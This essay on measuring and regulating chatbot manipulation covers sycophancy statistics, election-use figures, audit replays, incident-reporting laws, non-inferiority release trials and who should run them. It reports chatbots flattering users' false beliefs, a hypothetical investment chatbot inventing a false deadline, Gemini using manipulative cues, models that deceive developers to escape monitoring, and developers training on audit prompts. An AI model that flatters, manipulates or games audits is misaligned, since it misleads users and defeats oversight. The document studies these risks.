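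The false beliefs usually came from the user. Claude agreed with them too warmly, and the user then built on them. The potential for distorted beliefs, judgements or actions was moderate or severe in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. An average over all conversations therefore understates the risk in topics such as relationships and lifestyle.

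Users who left ratings gave more thumbs-up than usual to conversations with this potential. This agrees with OpenAI's experience and is another reason not to treat satisfaction as a sign of safety. Such conversations also became more common in the rated sample between late 2024 and late 2025, but the kind of people who leave ratings may have changed. To measure a trend properly, a developer would have to apply the same classifier to random samples from every month.

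None of these figures shows that a chatbot caused anything. *How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship* (2025), an earlier Anthropic study, gives an idea of how many people are exposed. It found that 2.9% of conversations were emotional or personal in purpose, and that companionship and roleplay together made up less than 0.5%. Anthropic deliberately left the reinforcement of delusions out of the study.

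A developer could measure an update's causal effect by releasing it to a random group of users first, as in stage 4 of the worked protocol. Suppose the usual rate of heightened attachment is 0.15% and an update raises it to 0.18%. The developer would need about 287,000 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. No laboratory could recruit that many people, but they are less than 0.1% of ChatGPT's weekly users. OpenAI already runs A/B tests and has a measure of attachment, so it would mainly have to combine the two.

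### Counting political conversations

The most detailed figures on political use come from Anthropic. Before the November 2026 midterms, it analysed 250,000 conversations from one week. Its *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that 5.75% of conversations in the United States touched on politics, policy or social issues, and 0.51% were about elections or voting. In about 0.01%, users asked whom or what to vote for, and 0.002% broke the company's election rules.

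The last two figures rest on very few cases. Even if the whole sample had been American, 0.01% would be 25 conversations and 0.002% would be five. With five cases, the true rate could easily be double or half the estimate. The definition of a political conversation matters even more. *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, an outside analysis of Anthropic's published data, put politics at about half a percent of US conversations, less than a tenth of Anthropic's broader figure. It also found that only 3% of political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation.

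A figure from an ordinary week can badly understate exposure when it matters most. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that on Election Day about 10% of US conversations touched on politics and more than 5% were about elections. The share about elections was roughly ten times as high as in the earlier sample. Most people wanted information, but they were much more likely to ask for help deciding in judicial races and ballot measures, where voters know less and a chatbot's suggestion might have more influence.

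These figures count requests and don't measure influence. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a case in which Claude advised voting for Karen Bass, the mayor of Los Angeles, over Nithya Raman, a city council member. That may have been a fair answer to a direct question, but it would be worrying if Claude favoured incumbents whenever anyone asked, and a count of requests can't show whether it does.

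### Who can check

When a chatbot may have caused harm, the company that might be at fault usually holds the records, chooses the questions and decides what to publish. In Sentinel, the FDA's system for monitoring drug safety, the agency chooses the questions, and manufacturers such as Merck don't hold the records.

Anthropic tried a partial remedy that spring (Anthropic, 2026). It let teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, design their own studies of about 250,000 conversations each and publish the results even if they were inconvenient. The researchers never saw a conversation, only categories and percentages produced by Claude. A badly worded question could lead Claude to sort conversations into misleading categories, and such errors were hard to catch because nobody could read the originals. The teams practised on a public set of chats, but some questions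 that had worked on those chats failed on the real data.

None of the three teams studied manipulation. The pilot also left out business customers and companies that build their own products on Claude, according to its Anthropic appendix. A chatbot on an investment site, like Ruth's, would normally be built by one of those companies. A regulator interested in financial manipulation would need the site's records as well as the developer's.

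Auditors can do one kind of surveillance without logs by sending a chatbot the same prompts every day and comparing the answers. This method would have suited Grok. If a change makes a chatbot raise a political subject in 5% of ordinary conversations, 200 test conversations will almost certainly include at least one case. If the rate is 1%, the chance is still 87%.

An audit might catch even persuasion that users barely notice. The covert chatbot in the eight-week trial brought up basic income in 3.4% of conversations, or about seven in a sample of 200 similar conversations. Because some of these mentions could be innocent, the auditor would need to compare them with responses to the same prompts from an earlier version or a rival chatbot.

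Smaller shifts take more prompts to detect. An auditor needs about 1,140 replies from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in manipulative replies from 2% to 4%. That still costs little compared with a human trial. Anthropic has published the method and prompts behind its test of political even-handedness, so anyone can repeat the test after an update. Two of its models scored 95% and 96% on it in April 2026.

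Unlike a real user's account, though, an auditor's new account does not have a year of history with the system, and its conversations are usually short. A developer that wanted to mislead auditors could also train its system on the published prompts. Auditors should therefore keep some prompts secret and use some accounts with long histories.

### What the law makes companies report

Three sets of rules require or encourage AI companies to report incidents. Two of them hardly cover manipulation.

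The State of California's *California SB 53* (2025) applies to developers of the largest models. They must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law recognises four kinds:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and a person dies or is injured;
- a catastrophic risk leads to harm;
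- the developer loses control of a model and a person dies or is injured;
- a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

The fourth kind concerns a model that deceives its *developer*, so a model that deceives its users can qualify only through the other three. The law treats theft by false pretences as a possible catastrophe if an AI commits it without meaningful human oversight, but only if a single incident contributes to more than $1 billion in losses or to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. If each victim lost $10,000, the fraud would need more than 100,000 victims to pass the loss threshold.

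New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses nearly the same four categories, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) confirms that its deception clause also protects only the developer. The usual deadline for reporting is 72 hours (New York State Senate, *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*). According to the *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, falls in share value don't count as property damage, so a chatbot that persuaded people to buy a collapsing stock might not be covered, however much they lost.

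*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how developers of the most powerful models can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Signing the Code is voluntary, but signatories must assess four risks in every case, and *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists harmful manipulation among them. They must also report serious incidents. The law firm BCLP gives the deadlines as two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five for a serious cybersecurity breach. The Code allows ten days after a death and 15 after serious harm to someone's health, including mental health.

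A suicide or a psychotic episode to which a chatbot contributed could therefore be reportable in Europe. It is much less clear whether smaller financial losses or changed votes would be. Latham & Watkins, another law firm, notes that the Code leaves the criteria for reporting open.

| Event | California | New York | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot invents a deadline; the user ignores it | No | No | No |
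| Chatbot invents a deadline; the user loses £3,000 | No | No | Unclear, probably not |
| Chatbot encourages a delusion; the user is taken to hospital | Not normally | Not normally | Probably |
| An AI acting alone defrauds 200,000 people of $10,000 each | Yes, if a single incident | Yes, if a single incident | Probably |

Another Californian law, SB 243, is more relevant to some of these harms. From July 2027, operators of companion chatbots must report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. That number measures one safeguard and excludes manipulation that doesn't involve a crisis.

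### A minimum report

California's report form has only four required fields: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved a model in internal use. IRMI, an insurance publisher, lists the same four for New York. A report need not identify the model version, include the conversation or give the number of users, and without these an investigator couldn't reproduce the behaviour or calculate a rate.

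A useful report of harm from persuasion would need at least seven fields. The table shows them completed for Ruth's case, supposing that she moved her money after the chatbot gave her a false deadline and that her son later complained.

| Field | Who supplies it | Ruth's report |
|---|---|---|
| Person affected and reporter | Reporter | Woman, 58; reported by her son with her consent |
| Exact system | Site and developer | Model version, system prompt, memory and tools on 14 March |
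| Conversation | User or site | Full transcript, protected from deletion |
| Before and after | User | Needed the money in three years for a roof; moved £10,000 that night |
| Harm and other causes | User | Lost £3,000; her brother had also recommended the fund |
| Replay | Independent auditor | False deadline in 46 of 200 replays, and 3 of 200 with the previous version |
| Exposure | Site and developer | 80,000 customers asked this version about funds in March |

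The replay makes it very likely that the update changed the chatbot's behaviour. It doesn't show whether the deadline or Ruth's brother persuaded her, so the report also has to include questions about other causes. The regulator can use the exposure figure to calculate a minimum rate. If 40 customers report false deadlines that month, at least one in 2,000 encountered one, and the replays suggest that the true rate is far higher.

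The form should accept a report from someone who lost nothing. If Ruth had closed the window, the attempt would still have been a process harm, and the replay would have worked just as well. Her complaint might also arrive before another customer moved his savings. If the form required a loss, reports about a retirement fund would be delayed by years.

Transcripts contain private information, so the reporter should be able to remove names and unrelated passages, and the regulator should keep the rest confidential. Developers would also have to keep old model versions running for auditors. OpenAI could restore the previous version of GPT-4o within a day because it still had it, but a complaint about pension advice may arrive long after a company has retired the model that gave it.

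## What result should stop a release, and who decides

Millions of people may be using a chatbot before complaints about it arrive. A trial before release can prevent some of the harm it might cause, but only if someone has decided in advance which result would stop the release and has the power to enforce that decision. People also need to agree what to compare the result with before they can use a finding such as "the chatbot moved opinions by 10 points" to decide on a release.

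### The choice of comparator

Suppose an investment company wants to replace its chatbot. It assigns 600 savers to each of five groups. One group gets no message, and each of the others gets the case for the same risky fund from a leaflet, a skilled salesperson, the old chatbot or the new one. The new chatbot moves opinions by 10 points on a 100-point scale. Under the company's rule, the new chatbot fails if it moves people over 3 points further than the comparator does.

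| Comparator | Its effect | Extra effect of the new chatbot | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No message | 0 | 10 | Fails |
| Leaflet | 5 | 5 | Fails |
| Old chatbot | 9 | 1 | Passes |
| Skilled salesperson | 11 | −1 | Passes |

A company that chose its comparator after seeing these results could choose its verdict too, which is another reason to register trials in advance.

A 3-point limit is far too strict when the chatbot is compared with no message, since even the leaflet would fail. Comparing the chatbot with a leaflet is a sensible way to track whether AI in general is becoming more dangerous, but it can't show whether this release adds to the danger.

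One reason to compare the chatbot with a person is that society already tolerates salespeople. But a chatbot that is only as persuasive as a salesperson could still be more dangerous, because it can talk to all of a company's customers at once, while a salesperson might see ten a day. The standard also depends on whom the company hires for the comparison. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, members of the public moved opinions by 4.7 points and coached elite debaters by 9.7. A chatbot with an effect of 8 points would fail the 3-point rule against the public and pass easily against the debaters.

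In 2024, OpenAI tested GPT-4o's persuasiveness by comparing its political articles and conversations with articles by professional writers. OpenAI found the model more persuasive in three of twelve comparisons but not overall, and rated the risk "medium", just above "low". Saman Samadi's *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim* uses this assessment as its main case study and argues that readers should be able to trace how a developer gets from the task to the result, the threshold, the safeguards and the remaining risk.

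The worked protocol compares each new model with the old one. That suits a decision about a single release, but it accepts the old model's level of harm as the baseline.

Whether a result should stop a release can depend heavily on what the model is compared with. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a trial in which 421 people in Britain talked to a Gemini model that was told to persuade them and given a list of manipulative techniques it could use, while 189 read flashcards instead. Gemini 3 Pro was significantly more effective than the flashcards on most measures, but not significantly more effective than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro. However, it used manipulative cues more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, even when its only instruction was to help a simulated user decide. A rule against any increase in cues, like the one in stage 0 of the worked protocol,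 would have stopped the release, but Google relied mainly on efficacy and released the model.

### Showing that a new model is no worse

The two Geminis could differ by a fairly large amount even though Google found no significant difference between them. One of Google's measures was willingness to sign a petition. If about 40% of people sign, the 95% interval for the difference would extend about 7 percentage points either way with 421 people per model, and about 9 points if the 421 people were split equally between the models.

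The rule for leaving stage 2 of the worked protocol deals with this problem by making the trial a *non-inferiority trial*. The researchers first choose a margin, the largest increase in harm they would accept, and the new model passes only if:

upper end of the 95% interval for (new model's effect − old model's effect) < margin

The investment company's new chatbot was 1 point more persuasive than the old one, and the margin was 3 points. If answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, 600 savers per group give an interval from −1.8 to 3.8 points. The upper end is above the margin, so the chatbot fails this stricter test, although it passed in the table above. With 1,600 savers per group, the same difference would have an interval from −0.7 to 2.7 points, and the chatbot would pass.

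Drug regulators have used margins for harm as well as for benefit. In 2007 researchers linked the diabetes drug rosiglitazone to heart attacks. The FDA responded in 2008 by asking makers of new diabetes drugs to show, before approval, that the upper end of the confidence interval for the drug's heart risk was below 1.8 times the comparator's risk. If it was still above 1.3 times, the company had to keep studying the drug after approval until it could rule out an increase that large. The FDA has since moved away from these fixed limits, but the two-step design suits chatbots well.

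A developer could rule out an extra effect of 3 points before release and 1 point afterwards. If the two models have the same effect, the first test needs about 1,100 people per group for an 80% chance of passing, and the second needs about 9,800. The developer could reach the larger sample through a randomised early release, as in stage 4 of the worked protocol.

Choosing the margin means judging how much harm to allow. Suppose each extra point of persuasion leads one customer in 1,000 to buy an unsuitable fund. With two million customers, a 3-point margin allows up to 6,000 extra bad purchases and a 1-point margin up to 2,000. A company with ten times as many customers should arguably accept a margin one-tenth as wide. Nobody yet has a reliable figure for how many bad purchases each point causes, so any margin chosen today is partly a guess.

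Careless research makes this kind of trial easier to pass. Suppose a new model moves attentive people by 14 points and the old one moves them by 9, but half the participants in every group ignore the conversation. The measured effects fall to 7 and 4.5, and a dangerous 5-point gap shrinks to 2.5, which is inside the margin. Drug researchers say a trial has *assay sensitivity* if it could have detected a real difference. A developer can check for this by adding a group that has a neutral chat. If the old model no longer moves people roughly 9 points more than neutral chat does, as it did in earlier trials, the regulator should disregard the result.

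One margin also can't cover every subject. King reports that success at manipulation in one domain did not predict success in another, so a model would need to pass a separate trial in each domain, such as finance, health and politics. If a harmless model has an 80% chance of passing each of three independent trials, it has only a 51% chance of passing all three. The developer would need larger trials to avoid holding back harmless models by chance.

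### Why a chatbot has no single benefit to weigh

Under a non-inferiority margin, any extra manipulation counts against the new model, whatever else it does better. Drug regulators can't work that way, because nearly every effective drug harms some patients. They ask whether the benefit is worth the risk for a particular group with a particular illness. Thalidomide caused the birth defects that led to the 1962 law, and it would be indefensible as a remedy for morning sickness. In 1998 the FDA approved it for a painful complication of leprosy, but doctors could prescribe it only under a programme with strict precautions against pregnancy.

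A regulator could attempt a similar calculation for an investment chatbot. If honest advice saves the average customer £40 a year in fees, and manipulation costs 0.5% of customers £3,000 each, the average customer loses £15 to manipulation and still gains £25 overall. This is still a serious problem, because among two million customers, 10,000 lose £3,000 each so that the rest can save £40. By contrast, a patient who risks a drug's side effects usually hopes to benefit from that drug herself, and a doctor can advise her on her own case.

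The calculation is hard even to begin for a general chatbot. The chatbot may help one user learn chemistry, help another fix a program, and persuade a third to stop talking to his brother. These effects have no common unit, and people disagree about whether some of them are harms.

Regulators could instead weigh one use at a time, as the FDA does when it approves a drug for a named condition. A chatbot that failed a trial on financial advice might still be fit for teaching chemistry, and the developer could release it but bar banks from building sales assistants on it, though users of a general chatbot could still ask it for financial advice. Access can also be limited by customer, as it is for thalidomide. Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) describes how Google at first gave Gemini 4 Argon only to a restricted group. Nothing suggests that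 persuasion was the reason, but the case shows that developers have options between full release and none.

### Limits that developers set for themselves

Google DeepMind (2025) introduced a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches this "critical capability level" if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in certain high-stakes contexts, and this could reasonably lead to severe additional harm. "Additional" means compared with a world without generative AI, so Google's formal baseline is the first or second row of the table above, not the previous model. The framework gives no number for this threshold or for the lower "alert threshold" meant to warn that a model is approaching it. Google calls the manipulation threshold exploratory.

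Google considers the risk in this domain acceptable if a model stays below the critical level. If a model reaches that level, a governance body inside Google decides whether safeguards have reduced the danger enough, based on a *safety case*, a structured argument that the model is safe to release. That body may take into account that other companies already offer equally capable models with weaker safeguards. This reasoning is sound for a single release, which may add little to the existing danger, but if every developer follows it, the most reckless developer sets the limit for all of them.

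Google may also move the alert threshold after a model has crossed it, provided it judges that the risk is still acceptable and the critical level still distant. There can be good reasons for this, such as discovering that a test was too sensitive. But no regulator has to agree to the change, whereas a regulator would closely question a drug company that moved its stopping rule after seeing the results.

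Google concluded that Gemini 3 Pro was not near the alert threshold. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), published in August, reports a similar conclusion about a newer model. Human studies found that the model had some ability to influence beliefs and behaviour, but its overall effect was below the alert threshold. The company added that its tests may not reveal everything a model can do, and that bad actors could use it on a large scale. Its testing has become more elaborate since then. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has about 15 pages on manipulation, including a section on independent testing, compared with about three in the Gemini 3 Pro report.

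METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* quotes OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, which graded each tracked risk, including persuasion, from "low" to "critical". OpenAI promised to release only models that scored "medium" or lower after safeguards. For over a year, OpenAI therefore had a written rule under which persuasion alone could stop a release.

That ended in April 2025. OpenAI limited the revised framework to risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or impossible to remedy. "Severe" meant thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI would handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, a ban on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, called the downgrade a mistake because models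 were becoming more persuasive.

OpenAI had a point, because persuasion usually does its damage slowly enough for people to respond. Google also describes the harm as slow and therefore recommends only moderate security for models that reach its threshold, but it kept the threshold. OpenAI's substitutes for a threshold work mainly after release, and users are least likely to notice and report slow harms.

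Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has thresholds for dangerous weapons and for AI that speeds up AI research, but apparently none for persuasion. The company relies on usage rules, including those on elections, and on tests such as the one for political even-handedness described earlier. These can lead it to retrain a model, but it has not published a score that would stop a release. By contrast, xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) includes harmful manipulation among the dangerous capabilities the company assesses.

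### What governments can stop

The European Union's AI Act has banned some manipulative AI since February 2025. Article 5 prohibits systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques when these seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A separate clause covers systems that exploit people's age, disability or difficult social or economic situation. Companies that break the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

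Ruth's chatbot would probably meet the first condition, since it invented a deadline. A lawyer would have more trouble showing that she would otherwise have kept her money where it was, and that £3,000 is a significant harm. A randomised trial could help show the chatbot's effect on her decision by measuring how many more savers move their money when it uses such tactics. But the ban concerns what a system does to people, so a model that is merely capable of manipulating them doesn't break it.

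The EU's Code of Practice comes closer to a release gate. Signatories must assess the risk of harmful manipulation, focusing on large populations and people who make high-stakes decisions. They must say in advance what level of risk they would accept, leave a margin for error, and hold back any model that exceeds that level. They send their assessment to the European Commission's AI Office, but they set the acceptable level themselves and don't wait for approval. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all signed, so even the two without their own formal persuasion threshold must assess this risk in Europe.

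The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on these models since August 2026. It can evaluate a model and require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. It seems to have the clearest legal route of any public authority to stopping a model because of manipulation. It does not appear to have done so yet, and would normally act only after release.

The United States has no equivalent. The June 2026 executive order rejected mandatory approval and called for a voluntary framework in which developers give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. That summer, the government went further than the order. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department used export controls in June to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models,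 which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

These cases show that the US government can hold back a model, but not that it could do so over persuasion, because export controls exist to protect national security and foreign policy. An official might argue that a model capable of swaying an election threatens those interests, but a chatbot that talks savers into bad funds clearly doesn't.

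An Illinois law signed in July 2026 will be the first in any state to require annual independent audits of large AI developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor might discover that a company ignored its own manipulation threshold. But companies don't need the auditor's approval to release a model, and they may release and retire several between audits. If a company has no threshold for persuasion, the auditor may have nothing to check.

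No authority, then, appears to be responsible for approving a model's persuasive effects before release. In most cases the developer decides.

### Who should run the trials

Drug companies run most of their own trials, and there are good reasons for AI developers to do the same. They have the model months before anyone else, can fix a problem and test again, and should pay to prove their product safe. But they also have a conflict of interest, because they want to sell it. In 2017 a Cochrane review led by Andreas Lundh found that drug and device studies sponsored by the manufacturer were about 27% more likely than other studies to report favourable results, even though regulators in that industry can inspect the data.

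AI developers also decide how much to publish. Fortune (2025) reported that Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without the safety report that critics said it had promised. Another Fortune article reported that OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1 because it was "not a frontier model", even though OpenAI presented it as more capable than GPT-4o, which had a report. A rule that applies only to "frontier" models also lets the company decide in its own favour which models the rule covers.

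A government institute has no chatbot to sell, and it can test rival companies' models by the same method. The UK AI Security Institute has already shown that a public body can run persuasion trials with tens of thousands of people. But governments want their own AI industries to succeed, and may go easy on a favored domestic company. A government that decides which chatbots are too persuasive can also be tempted to start with those that persuade people to oppose it. Secrecy would make that hard to detect, and The Information reported in November 2026 that the Trump administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework.

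Universities and specialist testing groups are further from both kinds of pressure. They can now more easily repeat Google DeepMind's nine manipulation studies on any model they can access, because the company has released the materials. But before a model is released, they can access it only if the developer lets them. Future of Life Institute (2025) counted five pages on external evaluations in OpenAI's 31.5-page report on its o3 and o4-mini models, and 16 on the company's own tests for the most serious risks.

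For Gemini 3 Pro, outside testers used about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism and threats to democracy, and found few overtly harmful replies. They chose their own methods, but Google chose the testers and summarised their findings. The testers examined only what the model wrote, and Google ran the study with human participants itself. A tester who depends on a developer for fees or for access to the next model has a reason to avoid offending it. Academics have a different incentive, because journal editors are more likely to want a paper about a dangerous chatbot than one about a harmless one.

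An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests a way to make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. Factories there had to hire auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors often reported readings just inside the legal limit. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) had auditors randomly assigned to some of the factories. These auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund and knew that someone might recheck their readings. They were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and their factories then polluted less.

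The same arrangement could work for persuasion trials. Developers would pay into a fund, and a public body would assign a qualified team to each new model, approve the comparator and margin before the trial, and rerun a sample of the conversations. The team would publish its results whether or not the model passed. The developer could still run its own earlier studies, which it needs to improve the model. Someone would have to ensure that the public body didn't use its choice of margin to protect the government from criticism. A court could review that choice more easily than a company's internal decision, because the margin and the reasons for it would be public before anyone knew the result.
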